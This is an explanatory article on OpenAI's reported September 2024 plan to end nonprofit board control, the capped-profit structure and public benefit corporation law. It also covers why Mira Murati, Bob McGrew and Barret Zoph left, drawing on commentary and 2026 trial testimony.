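# OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control and Mira Murati's departure, September 2024

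## How did a nonprofit come to control OpenAI, and why was that under strain by 2024?

On 25 September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, planned to turn its business into a for-profit benefit corporation that its nonprofit board would no longer control (*OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say*, 2024). The same day, chief technology officer Mira Murati and two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced that they were leaving.

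Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes a long weekly post of AI news and his often scathing commentary in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. That week's post, *AI #83: The Mask Comes Off*, treated the restructuring and the resignations as one story, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had won a total victory over the board meant to check him. Whether he was right depends partly on what power the board had to check Altman and how much of it remained by then.

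### A laboratory without shareholders

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They were concerned about Google, which owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory. In a May 2015 email, Altman argued that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff got "startup-like compensation", two aims that later came into conflict. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofit groups opposing the restructuring, quotes the email.

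The public reasoning for a nonprofit was simpler. In OpenAI's founding announcement (2015), Brockman and the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders", and that research free from financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. A company with shareholders is supposed to earn them a return, while a nonprofit has no owners to pay. If such a company built human-level AI, it might one day have to choose between its shareholders' return and a good outcome for everybody else.

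Donors pledged $1 billion, but much less arrived. By its own later account, OpenAI raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus credits and discounts on computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud service (OpenAI, 2024). The founders had expected progress to depend more on good researchers' ideas than on supercomputers, but they changed their minds as larger models kept getting better. By 2019 they estimated that they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), more than seventy times the cash they had raised. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

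### The company under the nonprofit

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and offer employees something like startup shares. To avoid giving investors the say they would normally get, OpenAI set up a chain of control running down from the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board sat at the top of OpenAI's structure. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, explained that directors at most companies represent the financial backers, but OpenAI's charter required its directors to represent the interests of "humanity". Investors could not vote on who joined the board. OpenAI (2019) listed eight directors, of whom three were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five were outsiders. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at a time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions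 where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

The board governed the subsidiary through a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned and which had the legal power to govern the business. By 2024 the chain had grown longer. The nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled the for-profit entity that took money from Microsoft and other backers, according to *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024).

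Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that each director had to further the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that the principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could enforce this duty by acting against directors who betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. Because those directors controlled the whole business, the attorneys general also had indirect power over it.

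OpenAI was open with investors about this, and put the warning in a large purple box at the front of their paperwork. Investors signed agreements that put the company's duty to its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and keeping that promise might wipe out OpenAI's investors. The April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a vehicle for investors in OpenAI, opens with a notice that the mission takes precedence over profit, that the company "may never make a profit", and that it may put all its cash into research. OpenAI also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", as it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed.

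The deal excluded AGI. The board would decide when OpenAI had built it, and Altman told the Senate that the right to govern it was reserved for the nonprofit. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, became the preferred partner for commercialising only pre-AGI technology. Even for that technology, Brockman told Fortune (2019), OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to grant any given licence, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission.

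### The profit cap

Investors accepted all this for the chance of a very large but limited return, which OpenAI called "capped profit". It limited first-round investors to 100 times the money they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Take someone who invested $1 million in that round. The most they could ever receive was $100 million. What happened to the rest depended on how well OpenAI did:

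| What the stake would earn with no cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | nothing |
| $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |

Even a fortyfold return, which is excellent for a venture capital investment, would have given the nonprofit nothing under the cap. The first round raised over $100 million, so its investors could collectively take more than $10 billion before any of their returns went to the nonprofit. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Its founders had that outcome in mind. They expected success to produce "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff, in which case nearly all of it would belong to the nonprofit.

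OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and expected the multiples to fall as the risk fell. By 2021 Altman was putting the cap on new investments at a single-digit multiple. *Non-profit motives* described a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the rise compounds, our investor's ceiling of $100 million passes $200 million after four increases and $600 million after ten. Investors willing to wait could therefore have kept profits that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

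### What a public benefit corporation is

Directors have different duties in a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that Reuters' sources described. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined* (2024) defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a stated public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. It has ordinary shares and shareholders. Press reports often call it a "benefit corporation", and Mowshowitz wrote "B-corporation", which is easy to confuse with "B Corp", a certification that a private organisation awards.

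The Delaware Code requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Suppose a year of extra safety testing would serve the mission but cost shareholders several billion dollars. A director bound only to the mission, and convinced that the testing was needed, would have to order it. A PBC director could also order it, but would have to weigh the shareholders' loss and could lawfully decide against the testing.

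A PBC director elected by a nonprofit has the same balancing duty as one elected by investors. Five of the campaigners, among them the corporate-law scholar Michael Dorff, made this a central point of a second letter to the attorneys general, *Not For Private Gain* (2025). They also pointed out that only significant shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's public purpose, and called the obligation "toothless in practice". They were writing as advocates, and a company can write stricter duties into its certificate of incorporation, as they recommended. But anyone judging the form in 2024 had little law to rely on. Delaware created it in 2013, and its Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, according to Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. By then OpenAI's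 business had been a PBC for nine months, under the name OpenAI Group PBC, though the nonprofit kept control of it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### November 2023

The board used its control over OpenAI's leadership once, in November 2023. By then it had shrunk to six people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company, and the other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, an internet entrepreneur; Tasha McCauley, a technology executive; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and made Murati interim chief executive.

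No investor, including Microsoft, could veto the directors' decision to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. If those employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

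Under the deal that brought Altman back, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when the board also added three outside directors, and two more joined by August. The outgoing directors had negotiated over the first new names and kept Altman off the board at the start, so Mowshowitz went too far, at least for those first directors, when he supposed that Altman had picked the new members to approve a restructuring. Even so, of the four people who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo was a director in September 2024.

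The new board kept the old one's legal power, including the power to dismiss Altman, but people's expectations of what would happen if it used that power had changed. Mowshowitz was already calling the board's control "nominal" when he denounced the plan to end it.

### The strain in 2024

Of the pressures on this structure, OpenAI talked most about the need for money. The 2019 estimate of $10 billion now looked small. In its December 2024 account, OpenAI pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were putting into AI and wrote that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined". It said investors were willing to back it but wanted conventional equity at that scale. A backer might treat $1 million as something like a donation, but not $1 billion, and OpenAI's existing terms capped returns, excluded AGI and left every important decision to people with no duty to investors.

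OpenAI's business was also no longer the one the structure was designed for. In 2019 OpenAI LP had around 100 employees and planned to work only on new technology, not commercial products. By the end of 2024 more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Meanwhile, some of the people most closely associated with OpenAI's original purpose were leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the superalignment team, left in the same week in May 2024. Their team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike publicly explained his resignation, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mowshowitz and the podcast host Nathan Labenz discussed his statement soon afterwards in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*. OpenAI then dissolved the team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power less than a year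 earlier. *Not for Private Gain* accuses OpenAI of breaking that promise.

John Schulman, another co-founder, left in August for Anthropic, a rival started by former OpenAI staff. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Remove Non-Profit Control and Give Sam Altman Equity* (2024) grouped Murati's resignation with his and Sutskever's. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support for that work at OpenAI, which had been Leike's complaint.

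At a weekly company-wide meeting, Altman conceded that OpenAI had outgrown its structure and said it would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025. He gave no details of what would replace it. Hays reported the remarks on 13 September, citing two people familiar with the exchange. Insiders had expected such a change since Altman's dismissal and return, which had drawn regulators' attention to the company's investors and operations. Asked about the meeting, a spokesperson said that the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist", but did not say whether it would keep control.

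## What did the reported plan propose, and was there a good case for it?

Anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI's business would become a benefit corporation outside the nonprofit board's control. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake. Investors' returns would no longer be capped, Altman would receive shares for the first time, and the company could be worth $150 billion. Lawyers and shareholders were still working on the plan, the timetable was uncertain, and the nine-person nonprofit board would still have to approve any change.

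OpenAI confirmed almost none of the reported plan that day. A spokesperson gave nearly the same answer as twelve days earlier, adding that the company was working with its board, and again did not say whether the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI gave most of the answers on 27 December, when it published its own proposal.

| Part of the plan | Reuters' sources, September 2024 | OpenAI on the record |
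|---|---|---|
| Legal form | For-profit benefit corporation | Delaware PBC (December 2024) |
| Control | Nonprofit board loses it | The PBC would "run and control" the business (December 2024) |
| Nonprofit's share | A minority stake | Shares at a "fair valuation", with no figure (December 2024) |
| Cap on returns | Removed | "Ordinary shares" (December 2024); explicit removal of the cap (May 2025) |
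| Altman's equity | He would receive some, amount unclear | The board had discussed it and decided nothing (September 2024) |
| Value of the company | $150 billion | $157 billion (October 2024) |

### What investors asked for

OpenAI's investors had capped returns and no say over its board, as they were reminded when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests".

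OpenAI needed investors' money. It expected to take in $3.7 billion in 2024 and lose about $5 billion, according to New York Times reporting cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On 2 October it announced that it had raised $6.6 billion from Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, at a valuation of $157 billion. This was the largest venture capital deal up to then. At the 2024 rate of loss, the money would have lasted about sixteen months.

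Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round could ask for their money back if the company had not changed its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Peak, citing the New York Times, reported instead that the investment would turn into debt. The accounts are compatible, since Reuters had described the round as convertible debt, a loan that turns into shares if an agreed event happens. If it doesn't happen, the investors remain lenders, and OpenAI owes them their money.

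OpenAI told a court in April 2025 that investors had insisted on terms "allowing redemption of invested funds with interest" if it failed to "simplify its capital structure", according to the filing quoted in Not For Private Gain, an open letter to the attorneys general from that month. A company's capital structure is the set of claims that investors and others have on its profits and assets, so the cap is part of it. OpenAI did not mention a demand to end the nonprofit's control in that passage, although press reports of the round described the condition more loosely, as becoming a for-profit company.

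The condition also made it expensive for the board to reject the restructuring, because OpenAI might then have had to repay $6.6 billion plus interest while losing billions a year. The letter's signatories asked whether the board had formally approved a funding round on those terms, and what information it had when it did.

In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz called $150 billion "way too low" for genuine equity in OpenAI, unless buyers expected its success to kill them before they could spend the money. By June 2026 the valuation was about $850 billion, according to *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026).

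### Altman's equity

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. In the exchange as AIChief reproduces it, Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." He had also said he held no shares because the board needed a majority of directors with no stake in the company.

After the Reuters report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had considered giving Altman a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. Altman told a staff meeting on 26 September that there were no plans for a "giant equity stake", according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also said that investors were concerned that Altman had no equity. That concern is understandable, because a chief executive without shares loses nothing directly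 when the shares fall. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said that the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and the mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made any decisions.

Two years later Altman still had no direct stake in OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair, in an interview published in October 2026, that his only exposure was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now regrets turning down shares and called that decision a "big trust-destroying thing".

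At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman on why he had not disclosed that small stake to the Senate. Altman's lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. Altman's 2023 answer was accurate about direct shares but incomplete.

Altman's other investments are a bigger concern. Molo showed the court a list of his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman could therefore profit from OpenAI's choice of business partners without owning any of OpenAI.

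### Mowshowitz's case against the plan

Mowshowitz argued that a charity's directors may not give away control that serves the charity's purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone, and its board controlled one of the companies most likely to build it. Letting that company leave the board's control would be "a blatant breach of the fiduciary duties of the board", he wrote. He said nobody had offered an argument that the change would serve the mission, and he quoted OpenAI's 2015 case for having no shareholders. He concluded that people could not rely on AI companies' promises or corporate structures, and needed laws instead.

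Delaware law gives the charge of breach some support. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a charitable foundation, the state's Supreme Court held that the people in control had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not For Private Gain relied heavily on this ruling. It argued that giving up control would threaten OpenAI's purpose so clearly that the board had no power to do it, even if no director who voted for it had a personal stake in it.

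But the directors' duty is to the nonprofit's purpose, and control is a means to it. If giving up control would make AGI more likely to benefit humanity, the directors could lawfully do it. Mowshowitz's charge of breach therefore depended on his claim that there was no good reason to give up control. He was right that OpenAI had given no good reason in public, but he was writing within days of a leak about an unfinished plan, when a company would not normally have published its reasons.

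His conclusion about laws is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether the plan was good. OpenAI had told the Senate in 2023 that nonprofit control kept it focused on its mission, and by September 2024 it was working on a plan to remove that control. Safeguards that a company can remove can't replace rules it has no power to change.

Mowshowitz was referring to SB 1047, a California bill then awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harms. Mowshowitz called the restructuring "the strongest closing argument I can imagine" for the bill and urged readers to mention it to the governor. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, four days after the Reuters report, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless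 of how risky their uses were. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

SB 1047 would not have stopped the restructuring, because it did not deal with who controlled a company. Its supporters could answer that this was an advantage, because the bill would have applied to OpenAI under any owner. Still, the restructuring was a much stronger argument for having some law than for the particular rules in SB 1047. Charity law in California and Delaware already applied directly to the plan, and the two states' attorneys general used it in 2025.

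### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's December proposal supplied the argument that Mowshowitz had found missing. It starts from the principle in the company's Charter that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of building AGI to influence how it affects society. Staying there was becoming far more expensive. OpenAI's lawyers later gave the example of GPT-3, released in 2020, which took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years before. They also pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion.

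None of those companies answered to a charity. If OpenAI fell behind, one of them would probably build AGI first, and the nonprofit would have full control of a company that no longer mattered much. OpenAI was also competing for researchers, and its rivals could offer them ordinary shares. On this view, less control over a leading company might serve the mission better than full control of a failing one. This is a serious argument that supporters of nonprofit control had to address.

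OpenAI also argued that the change would make the nonprofit rich. The nonprofit would exchange its claim on profits for shares in the PBC, at a price set by independent financial advisers, and become "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". It would then hire its own leaders and staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. It did very little such work at the time, and gave away about $2.6 million in its 2023 financial year. Altman said at the 2026 trial that the nonprofit's wealth was in equity it could not easily sell, and that until very recently it had lacked "the ability to make grants", as the Daily Journal reported. That was an exaggeration, since it had made more than $10 million in grants in 2020, but a claim on profits far in the future does provide very little money for grants now.

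Whether the exchange would leave the nonprofit better off depended on how successful OpenAI became. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps allowed investors and staff to take $500 billion in total, and that the nonprofit swapped its right to everything above that for 15% of the shares.

| OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money with 15% of the shares |
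|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | nothing | $60 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion |

With shares, the nonprofit would do better if OpenAI became merely a very large company, but far worse if it became as valuable as its founders had imagined when they designed the cap. The actual terms were never made public. In January 2025 the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) puts at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

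### Would a fair price have been enough?

In early April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general to halt the plan, focusing on getting the nonprofit fair market value for what it gave up, Fortune reported. But Not For Private Gain, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, argued that no price would be adequate.

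They argued that a charity has to use its assets for the purpose it was set up to serve, and can't substitute other good works. They compared OpenAI to a hypothetical nonprofit, founded to keep nuclear technology safe, that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about the charitable trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company. By their account, the court found that even a premium for control would not have made up for losing it. The case doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California, and a chocolate company is very different from one developing AGI, but it shows that a court has treated control as worth more than its market value.

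The letter is most convincing on what the nonprofit would have done with its money. Hospitals and schools are worth funding, but OpenAI did not explain how funding them would make AGI safe. A $30 billion endowment for AI safety research would have been much harder to dismiss. The signatories accepted that money can in principle buy influence over how AGI develops, but doubted that it could buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They were probably right, because the board could order a leading AI company to delay a model, and no rival company was offering to sell that kind of power.

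On the other hand, Altman's quick return in 2023 had shown that the nonprofit had less control in practice than in law. If the board could not realistically dismiss him again, it was giving up less than the letter suggested. OpenAI could not easily make this argument, because its lawyers maintained that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever" from those events.

The signatories also used the argument about competition against the restructuring. The claim that OpenAI had to stay ahead for humanity's sake makes sense only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building AGI than with Google or Anthropic doing it. The clearest reason to think so was OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first, which the restructuring would remove. OpenAI could have replied that it was more careful than its rivals, but the letter listed reports of hurried safety tests and a broken promise of computing power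 for safety research. Brockman had already been asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a PBC, and he answered that it needed to write its own rules, including capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

### Did OpenAI have to choose between control and capital?

A nonprofit that could not raise capital could still have served its mission in some ways. Under the Charter, the mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI, and the letter's signatories suggested that OpenAI could offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the government. But it would have had much less to offer if it had fallen behind, and its researchers might have preferred to choose their next employer themselves. OpenAI was right that it needed a great deal of money to matter, but it had not shown that it had to give up nonprofit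 control to get it.

In December OpenAI gave one reason that bore directly on control. It said the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories answered that the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so helped the mission, but could not put them ahead of the mission. They suspected that OpenAI wanted to change this. They also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its shares required ending nonprofit control. In May 2025 four of them and a fifth campaigner wrote in the second letter, Not For Private Gain, that OpenAI could simplify its shares and still put the mission above profit.

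By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that the cap would be removed. OpenAI has since completed a $122 billion funding round, Richmond reports, more than eighteen times the size of the October 2024 round, and the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. This is strong evidence that investors will buy shares in a company whose board a charity chooses, but weaker evidence that they would have accepted the broader control the nonprofit had in 2024.

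The cap was probably the greater obstacle. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. That argument is odd for the first investors, whose limit was 100 times their money, because if no company dominates, few of them would ever reach the limit, and keeping it would cost them little. But later investors had much lower caps. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between October 2024 and June 2026, so someone who invested in the October 2024 round with a cap of three or four times their money could have reached it in under two years.

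## Why did Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph leave?

Nobody has produced evidence that any of the three left because of the restructuring. The evidence that Murati distrusted Altman is much better, but most of it concerns 2022 and 2023, and she did not resign until September 2024.

The three ran much of OpenAI's technical work. Murati had been there for six and a half years and managed much of the company's daily business, according to Fortune (2024). When the board made her interim chief executive in November 2023, it said she already led research, product and safety. McGrew was chief research officer. Zoph, a vice president of research, ran post-training, which teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. He had joined shortly before ChatGPT came out and built the post-training team with John Schulman.

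### 25 September

Murati told Altman on Wednesday morning that she was leaving, and announced it on X a few hours later. She wrote that she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". Meyer and Goldman (2024) reported in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* that she praised Altman and the company, and planned to stay for a handover. Several employees reacted on the company's Slack with a "wtf" emoji, according to Bloomberg.

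By the end of the day, McGrew and Zoph were leaving too. Zoph told colleagues it was a personal decision about his career and felt like a natural point to look for something new. Altman announced both departures in a note to staff, which he also posted on X. He wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", but that Murati's timing made it sensible to handle the departures together, with a single handover. If that is true, Altman partly chose the shared date, so it is weaker evidence of a joint protest.

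Altman admitted that it was not natural for the change to be so abrupt. He said Murati had given him three reasons: there is never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to leave while OpenAI was in an upswing. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It was rolling out a new voice mode that week and was about to close a $6.6 billion funding round.

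The worry about leaks makes less sense. It explains why Murati would keep her plans from the staff, but Altman had little reason to leak the loss of his chief technology officer in the middle of a funding round. Commenters on an online forum suggested that OpenAI was forcing her out and she saw no need to make her exit easy for the company, or that Altman had known for longer than he claimed. They had no evidence for either. She may just not have wanted Altman to spend weeks trying to change her mind.

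### Who took over

Altman named no new chief technology officer in his note. Mark Chen became senior vice president of research, leading the research organisation with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman wrote that the plan had long been for Chen to succeed McGrew "someday", but that this was happening sooner than expected. Kevin Weil and Srinivas Narayanan would continue to run the applied team, which builds products, and Matt Knight became chief information security officer. Josh Achiam, a researcher, took a new post as Head of Mission Alignment.

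All six would report to Altman. He wrote that he had spent the past year or so mostly on the non-technical parts of the company and would now spend most of his time on the technical and product side. Murati's departure therefore gave him more direct control of OpenAI's research, whatever her reasons for leaving.

Achiam's job was to work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for the mission. Despite its name, the post was not about alignment research. It lasted less than eighteen months. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The job Altman had announced was much larger than the one a spokesperson described after the team was disbanded. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's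 mission to the world*, the spokesperson called the team a support function that had explained the mission to employees and the public, and said the whole company now did this work.

Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Weil and Narayanan had announced their departures in April, so at least half of the six people in Altman's new line of command had left within two years.

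### The restructuring, or November 2023?

Mowshowitz thought the timing of Murati's resignation, given the move to for-profit status, and her role in Altman's dismissal were both suggestive, but he allowed that the real reason "could be actual anything".

Murati's departure on the day Reuters reported the restructuring is little evidence that she objected to it. Reuters published that day because its sources had talked, and as chief technology officer she would almost certainly have known about the plan long before. Altman had already told the whole staff that OpenAI would move away from nonprofit control. Her leaving during the weeks when Altman was negotiating the company's future with investors is somewhat stronger evidence of doubts about that future, but she may well have chosen that moment because she had just finished two big product launches.

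Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, had expected Murati to leave for reasons unrelated to the restructuring. In *An OA update* (2024), a forum comment from early March, he put a 75% chance on her leaving or taking "some sort of clearly diminished role" by the end of the year, and a 90% chance on Sutskever doing so. The New York Times had just reported that Murati played a "pivotal role" in Altman's dismissal, and Gwern thought her internal response sounded desperate.

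Mowshowitz retold this as a 75% forecast of her departure, which makes it sound more precise than it was. He also credited Gwern with pointing out that Altman's notes on the events had failed to praise her. Gwern had actually noticed, after making the forecast, that OpenAI's March announcement about its investigation into the dismissal was flattering about Brockman and did not mention Murati.

Gwern won a $1,000 bet when Murati resigned. One correct forecast is not much evidence, but he made it six months before the Reuters report. A close observer could expect her to leave just from what had happened in November 2023. He didn't think her departure mattered very much, and called her "competent but not critical".

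Meyer and Goldman wrote that Murati's exit might benefit Altman, because investors would probably prefer a leadership team without anyone who had been associated with a coup against the chief executive, and OpenAI finally had one. This gives Altman a motive for wanting her gone, but it isn't evidence that he pushed her out.

OpenAI was also under more general strain. It had grown from about 750 employees in November 2023 to at least 3,500, by Meyer and Goldman's count from LinkedIn, and many of the newcomers came from ordinary technology companies. A researcher who had recently left told them that OpenAI had become "just another flashy tech co" and doubted the quality of its thinking about risk. In his own note, Altman described leading OpenAI as "all-consuming" and "relentless". This strain alone might have led any of the three to leave, though none of these accounts comes from them.

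### Murati's part in Altman's dismissal

In March 2024, Murati called the New York Times' account an attempt by the previous board "to scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims", according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later suggested that the Times had been broadly right.

According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Murati gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about Altman's management, and Sutskever took his concerns to the board in a 52-page memo. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own.

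Murati then helped bring Altman back. She exchanged 78 text messages with him over fourteen hours, some about whether he could return, and told him she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". She was also the first to sign the employees' letter threatening to leave. Fortune (2026) reported that one of her texts to Altman, "Sam this is very bad", became a popular internet joke during the trial.

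Toner sharply criticized Murati, saying she had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By Toner's account, Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and failed to see that she was the person who could do that.

### Her testimony in 2026

The court in Oakland played Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. She said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. She agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against one another. When a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always".

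The most serious allegation was about safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip this review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). After talking to Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel.

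Murati also said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared "the company completely blowing up" without one. This can be consistent with what she said about his honesty, because she could distrust him and still think that dismissing him so suddenly, with so little explanation, would destroy OpenAI.

Her evidence deserves some caution, because by 2026 she was running a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, and that Altman answered on the stand, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". But she complained about his management before her company existed. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman, Murati wrote that "constant panic" was causing chaos and that the company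 kept changing its priorities. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, so that she did not hear about them from others.

None of the testimony in these press accounts explains why Murati resigned in 2024. Harrison Dupré wrote that Altman's return set off a chain of departures that included Murati's, but this was the journalist's interpretation, not something Murati had said. Murati had put her complaints in writing in 2022 and then stayed for two years, including ten months after she helped Altman return. Distrust probably made her more willing to leave, but it can't explain the timing.

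Murati also did not present her complaints as a dispute about the mission. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", which is a surprising way to describe a disagreement about a safety review. Her testimony fits an executive who was tired of a difficult boss better than one who resigned to defend the nonprofit.

### Who was left?

Mowshowitz saw the departures as a purge. He wrote that essentially everyone who had not fully taken Altman's side in November 2023 had left, and that in the old OpenAI pictures "only Altman now remains". This was nearly true of a well-known March 2023 photograph of Altman with Murati, Sutskever and Brockman. By 26 September 2024, Sutskever had left, Murati was leaving and Brockman was on leave.

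When Murati left, two of OpenAI's eleven founders, Altman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba, still worked there full-time, and a third, Brockman, was on sabbatical until the end of the year. Brockman's absence doesn't fit the story of a purge, because he had resigned in support of Altman in 2023. He returned from the sabbatical, and by August 2026 he was announcing changes among OpenAI's senior staff.

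Mowshowitz also called Murati the only person left at OpenAI who had visibly opposed Altman. But Adam D'Angelo, who had signed the document dismissing Altman, was still on the board. If Mowshowitz meant only employees, the description still fits Murati poorly, because her visible actions in November 2023 mostly supported Altman.

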